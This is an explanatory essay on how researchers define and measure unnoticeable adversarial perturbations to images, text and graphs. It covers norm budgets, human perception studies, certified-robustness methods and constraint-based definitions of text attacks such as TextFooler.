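# How to define unnoticeable adversarial perturbations in text, graphs and reasoning tasks

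## What does "unnoticeable" mean, and why are images measured with L-p norms?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, in a way that should not change the correct output. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes. Spam filters were an early target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report for the US standards institute NIST, traces demonstrations against them back to 2004. The term "adversarial example" came later, from work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added faint patterns to photographs that the image network AlexNet had classified correctly. The network then labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper an ostrich, though a person could hardly tell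 the altered photographs from the originals.

An adversarial attack needs a rule about what the attacker may change. Without one the task is trivial, since the attacker could get the label "ostrich" by submitting a picture of an ostrich. The usual rule is that the change, called the adversarial perturbation, must be "imperceptible" or "unnoticeable", but researchers use these words for two different properties. A change is undetectable if a specified observer, human or machine, cannot tell the altered input from unaltered data. It is label-preserving if the correct output stays the same, whether or not anyone can see the change. For images, researchers have long used the size of the change as a proxy for both properties.

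### Measuring the size of a change

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel in colour. Let x be the original image, y its correct label and x′ the altered image. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the output of the model, with parameters θ, moves away from the correct label. The attack is then a search problem, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put in essentially this form:

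maximise L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The number ε is the budget, and the perturbation set contains every x′ that satisfies the condition. The defender chooses θ to minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data. The perturbation set therefore determines both what counts as an attack and what a model is trained to withstand.

The double bars stand for an L-p norm, a measure of the length of a list of numbers v:

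‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The L-2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change increasingly dominates the rest, and in the limit, L-infinity, only the largest change matters. L-0 counts the entries that differ. It does not come from the L-p formula and is not strictly a norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe these three as the measures in wide use.

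Here are three ways to alter a greyscale image of three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Alteration | New picture | L-0 | L-2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge every pixel by 8, up or down | 108, 142, 208 | 3 | 13.9 | 8 |
| Repaint the middle pixel | 100, 210, 200 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Slide everything one place right, the last pixel moving to the front | 200, 100, 150 | 3 | 122.5 | 100 |

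The L-2 entry in the top row is √(8² + 8² + 8²) = √192, or about 13.9. An L-infinity budget of 8 lets the attacker nudge all the pixels but not repaint one, while an L-0 budget of 1 allows the reverse. Papers usually divide brightness by 255, so the nudge of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031, which is the most common L-infinity budget for small colour photographs.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies the L-infinity norm by the limited precision of digital images. These often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to a change that the file format would discard, and the L-infinity norm caps the change to every pixel at that level. Such small changes can still greatly alter the model's output because they add up. If a model multiplies each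 of n inputs by a weight of average size m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the worst direction moves the total by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so shifts of 1/255 move the total by about 590 times the average weight size.

The hardware argument covers only very small budgets. In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25, a quarter of the whole range, for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They reasoned that each MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Anyone can see a change of 0.25, so this argument supports the claim that the digit stays the same, rather than the claim that the change is invisible.

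### Three jobs for one number

For images, the bound on the size of a change has three purposes, which are easily confused. It keeps the change small, which a program can check without human judgement. It is also supposed to hide the change from observers, which matters for security because people who spot an attack can often stop it by ordinary means. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives the example of a traveller in disguise at an airport, whom guards can detain. Finally, the bound is supposed to preserve the true label, because if a change has turned a 3 into an 8, a model that answers "8" has made no mistake.

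Adversarial training also relies on perturbations leaving the correct label unchanged, because developers give each altered image the label of the original instead of labelling it again. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a heuristic labeller that copies labels from nearby points.

The properties come apart in both directions. Some attackers stamp a conspicuous patch on a photograph, which hides nothing and leaves the label alone; Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, cite such patches as a sign that researchers disagree on whether an attack must be imperceptible at all. Conversely, a careful forger can redraw a 3 as a perfectly natural 8. A reader who never saw the original notices nothing, and the label has changed. (Much therefore depends on whether the observer has the original to compare.)

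Definitions in the field have mostly not separated changes that people cannot see from changes that leave an image's content the same. Szegedy and colleagues expected networks to be stable because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image", and they called the same perturbations imperceptible. Vassilev and colleagues move in one sentence from a change that a human cannot observe to an image that humans still assign to its original class. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (June 2026) still treated imperceptibility as the requirement that ensures unchanged content.

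If people cannot tell two pictures apart side by side, they can hardly give them different labels. That reasoning is sound, but it assumes the change is invisible, and a norm bound ensures only that it is small. Carlini and Wagner conceded that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and Mądry and colleagues left better notions of similarity to future work.

### Testing the proxy on people

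Sharif and colleagues asked whether closeness in an L-p norm is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike.

Earlier work on rotated and shifted photographs showed that two images can look alike without a small L-p distance between them. A picture of a dog, turned and moved slightly, is still plainly the same picture, but nearly every pixel has a new value, as in the bottom row of the table above. In two such examples of 32 by 32 pixels, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A norm bound tight enough to be useful excludes these images, although networks misclassify them.

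To test sufficiency, they ran three online studies, one per norm, with 399 participants in the United States. Each participant saw 25 images from one of three groups and picked the best of ten labels for each. The first group was unaltered, the second held adversarial examples made to mislead a network but not people, and the third held images made to mislead both, at a similar or equal distance from the originals. For the digits, a team member made this third group by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible while watching the network's output. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, an algorithm steered the changes towards or away from structural resemblance to the original. The figures below give the share of answers that matched the true label.

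| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Made to mislead the network | Made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-0, MNIST | 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L-2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the digit experiment, with under 5% of the pixels changed on average, people almost never gave the original label, and they were nearly as confident in their answers as people who saw clean digits. An ordinary L-0 budget therefore allows images that people see as different digits. Ordinary attacks do not necessarily produce such images, and Sharif and colleagues note that the usual L-0 attack left human accuracy unchanged.

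The two CIFAR-10 results deserve more caution because the budgets were large. Sharif and colleagues chose the L-2 limit of 6 themselves because they found no accepted limit in the literature. They took the L-infinity budget of 0.1, which is more than three times 8/255, from Goodfellow and colleagues. That earlier work applied it to images on a different numerical scale, so the two budgets are not directly comparable. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower thresholds might restore sufficiency, though the attacks might then fail.

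They also measured only whether people still give an altered image the same label, which is narrower than "perceptual similarity" suggests. Participants named what they saw, but nobody asked them whether the picture looked altered, so the studies don't show whether the changes were unnoticeable.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) later reported a survey in which 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been attacked. They did poorly at 1/255, recognised most altered images from 4/255 upwards, and succeeded more than 80% of the time at 8/255, the standard budget. They knew what to look for and saw several versions of each bird, so a casual viewer would probably notice less. Still, the standard budget does not make a change invisible. It can also make an image's label wrong. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024)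 estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer match their original labels.

Researchers have proposed several measures closer to perception: SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure; FSIM, which compares edges and other low-level features; the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move across the image; and LPIPS, which compares the activity two images cause in a neural network and which *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used to define a perturbation set. None of these measures fully solves the problem. Sharif and colleagues found a higher SSIM between pictures of two different animals (0.89) than between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it (0.77). LPIPS itself relies on a neural network, and appliedAI, a German AI institute,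 showed that attacks on a classifier can distort LPIPS scores as well.

Some recent work no longer claims that its perturbations are invisible. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports LPIPS and SSIM for its perturbations and does not call them imperceptible, even at 8/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) keeps the 8/255 budget but describes the change only as small and within budget.

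### Text classifiers, graphs and the timing of an attack

A text classifier assigns a class to a passage, for example by labelling a film review positive or negative, or an email spam or legitimate. Unlike an image, the passage reaches the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a list of numbers before it computes anything else. The attacker normally edits the text rather than those numbers, for example by swapping a word or misspelling one.

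A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Nodes can also have features, such as a row of zeros and ones that records which words a paper contains. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) represents such a graph with an adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and a feature matrix X, which has one row per node. In node classification, the model receives a single large graph with labels for a few nodes and predicts the labels of the rest, such as the topics of the remaining papers.

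A graph neural network does this by mixing information along the edges. The graph convolutional network that Zügner and colleagues attack computes

Z = softmax(Â · ReLU(Â X W₁) · W₂)

Here Â is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself and each entry divided by √(dᵤdᵥ), where dᵤ and dᵥ are the numbers of links at the two nodes. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's features with a weighted mix of its own and its neighbours'. W₁ and W₂ are weights the network learns, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and softmax turns the result into class probabilities. Since the mixing happens twice, a prediction depends on nodes up to two links away.

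A single edge can matter a lot in a small graph. Suppose three papers are linked in a chain, 1–2–3. In one round of mixing, the network computes paper 1's new features by giving weight 1/2 to its own features, about 0.41 to those of paper 2, and 0 to those of paper 3. Adding an edge between papers 1 and 3 makes every weight in the graph 1/3, so the network computes the same probabilities for all three papers, whatever words they contain. In real graphs this mixing usually helps because connected nodes tend to resemble each other or share a class, a tendency called homophily. But it also lets an attacker change the prediction for one node by tampering with another.

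Attacks also differ in timing. An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model, while a poisoning attack alters the data the model learns from. The two are easy to separate for photographs, but Zügner and colleagues point out that they overlap in node classification. The unlabeled nodes are already in the graph during training, and developers typically train the model on that graph, so a false edge added to mislead one prediction also ends up in the training data. The observer may also differ, since an evasion attack must go unnoticed by whoever sees the single input, and a poisoning attack by whoever inspects the dataset.

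## Why is counting changes not enough for text and graphs?

The simplest substitute for a norm bound on text or graphs is a limit on the number of changes, such as words replaced, characters mistyped, or edges added or removed. These limits resemble the L-0 budget for images. Text also has a counterpart of the L-2 norm, which measures how far a change moves a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside a model. Under every one of these measures, some small changes alter the correct answer and some large changes do not.

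### Words and characters

When an attacker only swaps words, the sentence keeps the same number of words, so a program can count the positions that changed. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) sets a budget on this count, letting the attacker replace at most R words of a sentence, each with a synonym from a fixed table.

Counting by position breaks down once the attacker can add or delete words. One new word at the front pushes all the others along by a place, much as sliding a picture by one pixel changes nearly every value. Edit distance avoids this problem. Its best-known form, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, define it one character at a time. Write a′ and b′ for what is left of the strings a and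 b without their first characters:

- If one string is empty, d(a, b) is the length of the other.
- If the first characters match, d(a, b) = d(a′, b′).
- Otherwise, d(a, b) = 1 + the smallest of d(a′, b), d(a, b′) and d(a′, b′).

The three terms in the last line stand for a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. The same rule works with whole words as the units. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that this distance is a proper metric. It is never negative, is zero only for identical strings, and is the same in both directions, but none of these properties concerns what the strings mean.

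The number of edits to a sentence doesn't measure how much its meaning changes. Deleting one word, or four characters including a space, turns "The film is not good" into "The film is good". Changing a single letter can also reverse the meaning, as when "The ending is now clear" becomes "The ending is not clear". But "This movie bored me" and "I found that film dull" express the same opinion without sharing a word. They are five word edits apart, the largest possible distance for two sentences of these lengths.

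For images, ε can be made so small that the change to each pixel is negligible. The smallest possible change to a text is one edit, which can be enough to reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a tighter budget does not solve the problem.

A low count does not make a change unnoticeable either. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows an attack that changes a commercial sentiment service's output from negative to positive by replacing "I" with "Excellent". The attack changes only one word, but most readers would probably notice it.

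### Distances between word embeddings

The list of numbers that a model uses for a word is the word's embedding. For two embeddings m and n, Wang and colleagues give two common measures. One is the Euclidean distance, which is the L-2 norm of m − n. The other is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (m₁n₁ + … + mₖnₖ) / (‖m‖₂ · ‖n‖₂)

Cosine similarity compares only directions. The embeddings (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, although their Euclidean distance is about 2.2.

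Models usually learn word embeddings from the contexts in which words occur. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" can therefore lie close together, because they occur in similar sentences. "Counter-fitted" embeddings pull known synonyms together and push known antonyms apart. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used these embeddings and allowed a word to be replaced only by one of its eight nearest neighbours, within a distance limit.

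Jia and colleagues considered treating a word, its neighbours, their neighbours and so on as one word. This put 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", because small differences between neighbours accumulated over many steps. They therefore measure every substitution from the original sentence and forbid swapping the same word twice.

Embedding distance also fails on some harmless changes. Readers easily understand "terribel", but a fixed vocabulary may have no embedding for it, so there is no distance to calculate. When a paraphrase has a different number of words from the original, there is no obvious way to pair the words for comparison.

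### Edges

For graphs, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, write the attacker's limits in a general form. With A′ and X′ for the altered adjacency and feature matrices, the attacker maximises the number of wrong predictions subject to

d(A′, A) ≤ Δ_A and d(X′, X) ≤ Δ_X

For attacks that modify edges, their benchmark sets Δ_A as a fixed share of all the edges in the graph.

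The three-node path 1–2–3 shows what such a count can miss. Its edges are 1–2 and 2–3. If someone swaps the names of nodes 1 and 2, the edges become 1–2 and 1–3. Comparing the adjacency matrices shows one edge removed and one added, which changes four entries because the matrix records each edge twice. Yet the graph is still a path of three nodes. Deleting an edge counts as only one change, but it disconnects the path. If the task were to decide whether a graph is connected, the deletion would reverse the correct answer, while the renaming would not affect it.

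Relabelling matters most when a model classifies whole graphs, such as molecules. Atoms have no natural order, so their numbering is arbitrary. Graph neural networks generally ignore the numbering, so relabelling does not change their output, but a budget on the raw matrix treats two differently numbered copies of the same molecule as different inputs. A fair distance would compare two molecules under every possible numbering and keep the smallest count, but even 20 atoms allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ numberings. In a citation network, by contrast, each node is a particular paper with its own text. Swapping two papers' citations while their texts stay in place creates a false record, so the distance should count those changes.

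Citation networks have a different problem, which is where the changes fall. Cora, a standard test dataset, has 2,708 papers and 5,278 edges. A budget of 5% allows an attacker to change 263 of them. If the attacker spread the changes evenly, they would touch at most 526 papers, one edge each, but nothing in the budget requires this. The average paper has about four neighbours, and many have only two or three. The attacker could remove both edges from 131 papers that have two neighbours, or join a single paper to 263 unrelated ones. The figure of 5% describes the whole graph, whereas the network classifies a paper from its close neighbourhood. (Whether the paper's correct topic changes along with its citations is a separate matter, on which the count gives no information.)

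Limits for individual nodes help somewhat. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) combines a limit on changes to the whole graph with a separate limit for each node. But removing one edge still takes away half the neighbours of a node that has two, and only 1% of the neighbours of a node that has 100.

### Why researchers still count

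A program can count changes without human judges or a second model. Counting also makes results comparable. Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark partly because earlier studies had used different datasets and limits, which made fair comparison hard. Most importantly, a limit on the count defines an exact set of permitted inputs, so researchers can try to prove something about all of them.

Proving robustness is valuable because attacks can miss a model's failures. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, trained a classifier of film-review sentences to withstand typing errors. Under an established attack limited to three typos per sentence, its accuracy was 74.9%. When they checked every permitted combination of typos, the classifier was correct under all of them for only 25.8% of sentences.

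Such exhaustive checks soon become impossible. A sentence of 20 words with eight substitutes per word has 596,001 versions with at most three swaps, and about 10¹⁹ if every word may change. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues used had a median of 10³¹ versions. A certificate is a proof, obtained without checking every version, that the model's prediction stays the same for all of them.

### Interval bounds over lists of synonyms

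Jia and colleagues begin with a list of allowed substitutes for each word. They then find the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and its substitutes by taking the lowest and highest value in each coordinate. For example, if a word and its two substitutes have the embeddings (0.9, 0.4), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1), the box runs from 0.6 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the second.

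The method then passes the box through the network, one layer at a time. If a layer computes 2a − b from the two coordinates, its lowest possible output is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 and its highest is 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. The three real words give only 1.4, 1.0 and 1.5, so the interval is wider than necessary, but it always includes the output for every real word. If the correct class's lowest possible score at the last layer is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction.

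The excess width accumulates with each layer, so the final intervals for ordinary networks are usually too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the bounds tight. On IMDB film reviews, their best model was provably correct under all allowed substitutions for 74.2% of reviews. A search for attacks failed to fool it on 75.0%, so the proof was nearly as strong as it could be. The training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

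A box lets every position vary at once, so a limit of three changes needs a different shape. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues take the embeddings of all sentences with exactly one change and move each of them three times as far from the original. The region spanned by these points and the original contains every sentence with up to three changes. If x is the original and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the shifts caused by three separate changes, then the average of x + 3d₁, x + 3d₂ and x + 3d₃ is x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃, the sentence with all three changes. From the first layer onwards, the method uses interval bounds. Verification takes as much computation as two runs of the network, while an exhaustive check of three typos needed up to 1,436,026 runs.

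Interval bound methods need short lists of substitutes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that if any word may replace any other, the box at each position covers the entire vocabulary. The region then contains every sentence of the same length, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label. Researchers restrict the attacker to synonyms partly because the proof would otherwise fail. Interval bounds also assume a fixed length, so they can't cover insertions or deletions.

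### Certificates for edit distance

Abad Rocamora and colleagues cover insertions and deletions by limiting how much one character edit can change the output. If g is the predicted class's lead over a rival and G is the most that one edit can change this lead, the prediction stays the same for at least g/G edits, rounded down. With G = 1, for example, a lead of 2.7 guarantees that two edits won't change the prediction. They calculate G by multiplying together a bound for each layer, and during training they divide each layer's output by that layer's bound so that G never exceeds 1.

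The guarantee is certain and takes one run of the network, but the constraint can sharply reduce accuracy on unaltered text. In one configuration, accuracy on short film-review sentences fell from 87.2% to 66.6%, compared with 55.7% for always choosing the most common class. The method applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the text, but not to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

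| Source | Permitted changes | Texts | Accuracy on unaltered text | Correct under every permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Any number of words, from lists of substitutes | IMDB film reviews | 81% | 74.2% |
| Huang, Stanforth and colleagues | Up to 3 keyboard typos | Film-review sentences | 74.2% | 73.1%, by exhaustive check |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | 1 character edit | AG-News articles | 74.8% | 38.8% |
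| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | 2 character edits | AG-News articles | 74.8% | 13.9% |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | 2 character edits | 50 articles from a fake-news dataset | 98.0% | 75.3% |

Randomised smoothing reaches larger models by giving up certainty. Instead of classifying a text once, it makes many random variants, classifies each and takes a vote. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the variants by deleting words or parts of words at random. Suppose the procedure deletes each word with probability 0.9, and the classifier labels 98% of the resulting fragments "spam". An attacker now replaces r words. With probability 0.9ʳ, the procedure deletes all r of them, and the remaining fragment is one that the original text could equally have produced. The share of votes for "spam" on the altered text is therefore at least

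0.98 − (1 − 0.9ʳ)

This comes to 0.51 for six replacements, still a majority, but drops to 0.46 for seven, so the proof fails. A similar argument covers insertions and deletions. The method estimates the vote from 4,000 random variants, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Deleting more words strengthens the proof but leaves less text for classification. Long texts can usually lose more words, so AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with length. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues tested it on four tasks with RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. Compared with earlier smoothing methods, its proofs covered over 50% more edits on average, and accuracy on unaltered text fell by at most two percentage points. The median number of texts in the certified set grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, that amounts to perhaps only four or five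 more edits, because each further replacement multiplies the set by up to ten million.

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on questions from Yahoo! Answers. The paper does prove a bound on how far a model's output can move, using the model's slope and curvature, and its training method aims to keep both small. But the 90.7% is the model's measured accuracy against one attack, not a certified guarantee, and it covers only 1,000 questions that the model had already answered correctly. The model's accuracy on all unaltered questions was 63.3%. A stronger attack could lower the 90.7%, as the exhaustive check of typos lowered the film-review classifier's accuracy.

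### Exact verification of graph networks

Interval bounds can fail to certify a prediction that is safe. An exact verifier, given enough time, always determines whether the prediction is safe. Liu and colleagues built one for graph networks, called GNNev. The user lists the "fragile" edges, which the attacker may add or remove, and sets the budgets. GNNev gives each fragile edge a yes-or-no variable and translates the budgets and every layer of the network into equations and inequalities. It then adds the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one. A general-purpose solver searches for values that satisfy all of these constraints. Any solution is an attack, and if no solution exists, the prediction is robust.

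With three layers, a prediction can depend on nodes up to three links away, and the number of such nodes grows quickly with each added layer. GNNev therefore starts with the last layer alone and allows its inputs to take any value within precomputed bounds. If no attack is possible even then, the proof is finished. Otherwise, GNNev adds the preceding layer and tries again.

Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with an earlier verifier on attacks that could delete any two edges. For every node, GNNev either found an attack or proved that none existed, taking at most 40 seconds per node on Cora and 120 seconds on CiteSeer, another citation network. To match the earlier tool, this comparison checked only whether the predicted class could lose to one specified rival. In most of their wider tests, a small budget was enough for GNNev to find an attack. Liu and colleagues note that a newer verifier,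 RobLight, is faster for changes to edges, though it doesn't handle changes to features.

Two deletions are far fewer than the 263 changes that a 5% budget allows on Cora. A certificate for deletions also doesn't cover an attacker who adds a citation. Additions are harder to certify because the computation grows quickly with the number of fragile edges, and Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers that an attacker could link. When testing additions, Liu and colleagues made only a sample of the missing edges fragile.

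### What a certificate proves when the set is wrong

A robustness certificate proves that a model gives the same answer for every input in a set. That answer is correct throughout the set only if all the inputs have the same correct label, which the proof assumes.

If a sentiment classifier is certified robust to any one-word edit of "The film is not good", it must give the same label after "not" is deleted, so it gets one of the two sentences wrong. Keeping the old prediction after the true label has changed is called over-robustness. A perfect classifier could not have this certificate, so beyond some point a higher certified score means a worse model.

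Real sets of allowed changes also contain doubtful members. The exhaustive search by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues found "choose tour reaction" for "choose your reaction", and "fails aloud in execution" for "fails loudly in execution". Neither change reverses the opinion, but "aloud" is hardly a synonym for "loudly". Jia and colleagues chose substitutes that "ought not to change the label", relying on earlier work in which people judged that similar substitutions kept it. Their 74.2% is therefore a mathematical result that depends on the empirical premise that these substitutes keep the label.

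With graphs, the set of allowed inputs can include some that have no correct answer. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, adding or deleting an edge can easily produce a chemically impossible structure. Liu and colleagues found that one such change could make a network wrongly report the property it was trained to detect in 12.7% of cases, and their illustrated examples are invalid molecules. A chemist might reasonably ignore such failures. The same tool's results are more informative when the set reflects changes an attacker can actually make. In a fraud-detection dataset from Amazon, changing only the length of a username, within a range of 1 to 10, altered the prediction for 29.1% of the accounts tested.

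The length of the text also matters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the news texts they could certify for one character edit averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for those they could not. They suggest that one edit changes the meaning of a long text less. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for preserved meaning. It is least reliable for short texts, because any two sentences of at most five words are within five word edits of each other. Certifying a five-word review for five word edits would therefore prove that the model assigns the same label to every review of five words or fewer.

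## Which constraints have been proposed for text?

A limit on the number of edits controls how much of a text an attacker may rewrite, but not how the edits affect its meaning or its reader. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, looked for a text equivalent of the invisible change to an image. They observed that "two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable". An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by an amount nobody sees, but anyone who compares two versions of a sentence can find the swapped word. The paper therefore defines an adversarial example by a list of separate conditions rather than a single measure of distance.

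### A goal and a list of constraints

Let F be the model, x a text that it classifies correctly and x′ the altered text. A goal function G is true if the attack achieves its aim, which may be any wrong label, one particular wrong label or, against a translation system, a change to every word of the translation. Each constraint Cᵢ compares x′ with x and is also either true or false. The attack succeeds if

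G(F, x′) is true, and Cᵢ(x, x′) is true for every i

The perturbation set consists of all texts that satisfy every constraint. Only the goal depends on the model F, so the set is the same whichever model is attacked.

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four categories and illustrate each with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

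| Constraint | What it requires | An alteration that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text appears unmodified | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

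The last alteration is grammatical and keeps the meaning, but Shakespeare never used "gonna", which first appears in writing in 1806.

Overlap constraints require the change to be small, as measured by edit distance, for example. Non-suspicion constraints require that a reader who has never seen the original can't detect the change. Semantic constraints require the meaning to stay the same, as a proxy for preserving the label, because texts with the same meaning usually have the same correct label. Morris and colleagues give an exception. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespearean English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Texts with different meanings can also share a label, as "The film is superb" and "The film is good" do, since both are positive reviews.

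For this reason, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, list preserving the label as a separate criterion. Without it, an attacker could defeat a sentiment classifier by replacing "amazing" with "awful". They argue that only people can judge whether a text still deserves its label.

The appropriate constraints depend on the attacker's situation. Someone who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but someone who shares an illegal PDF may not need to hide the changes, because the readers know about them and don't mind. The same sentence can also look normal in a small child's homework but suspicious in an academic paper. The scheme is therefore a template for definitions, and each user must choose the constraints and how strictly to apply them.

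### How programs check the constraints

An attack may try hundreds of versions of a text, far too many for human judges, so researchers replace the constraints with automatic scores. The best-known example is TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built around this definition:

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε

Here Sim is a similarity score and ε is the lowest score allowed. For images, ε was a ceiling on distance. TextFooler works as follows:

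1. It deletes each word in turn and records how much the model's prediction changes, then starts with the word that matters most.
2. It collects up to 50 nearest neighbours of that word among counter-fitted embeddings, provided their cosine similarity exceeds a minimum.
3. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and computes a sentence embedding, a single list of numbers for the whole passage, with a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder. Candidates stay only if the cosine similarity is above ε.
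5. If any candidate changes the prediction, it picks the one with the highest similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most reduces the model's confidence and moves on to the next word.

Against BERT, an early pretrained language model, TextFooler cut accuracy on film-review sentences from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing 16.7% of the words.

TextFooler's only direct check on grammar is the part of speech. Other researchers use LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker with thousands of rules, or measure fluency with a language model. Xu and colleagues score a sentence s of |s| tokens by

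log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8

where P(s) is the probability that the language model assigns to the sentence. Long sentences have low probabilities simply because they are long, and the division partly corrects for this. It divides by about 1.7 for a sentence of 7 tokens and by about 3.0 for one of 19. The difference between the scores of the altered and original sentences then measures lost fluency. It agreed well with people's ratings of three attacks. Xu and colleagues had first tried a classifier trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but it rated jumbles of words as very acceptable.

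### Retesting TextFooler on people

Jin and colleagues asked human judges whether film-review sentences altered by their attack were similar to the originals. The average score was 0.91, counting "similar" as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. The judges also assigned the same label to the original and the altered sentence in 92% of cases.

Morris and colleagues asked a more pointed question and got a different result. They ran TextFooler and an earlier synonym attack, GeneticAttack, on three sets of reviews. For each attack on each dataset, they drew 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings per example. Judges saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4 ("agree"),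 but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

They attribute much of the gap to wording, because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had a related problem in the trial run for *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, so the researchers added an explanation and an example to the instructions.

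LanguageTool found more grammatical errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. To test non-suspicion, Morris and colleagues mixed original and altered film-review sentences and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. Judges were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They flagged 57% of the altered sentences and 19% of the originals. Many alterations therefore passed as normal writing, at least in single sentences of about 20 words. (Larger studies have since tested more attacks.)

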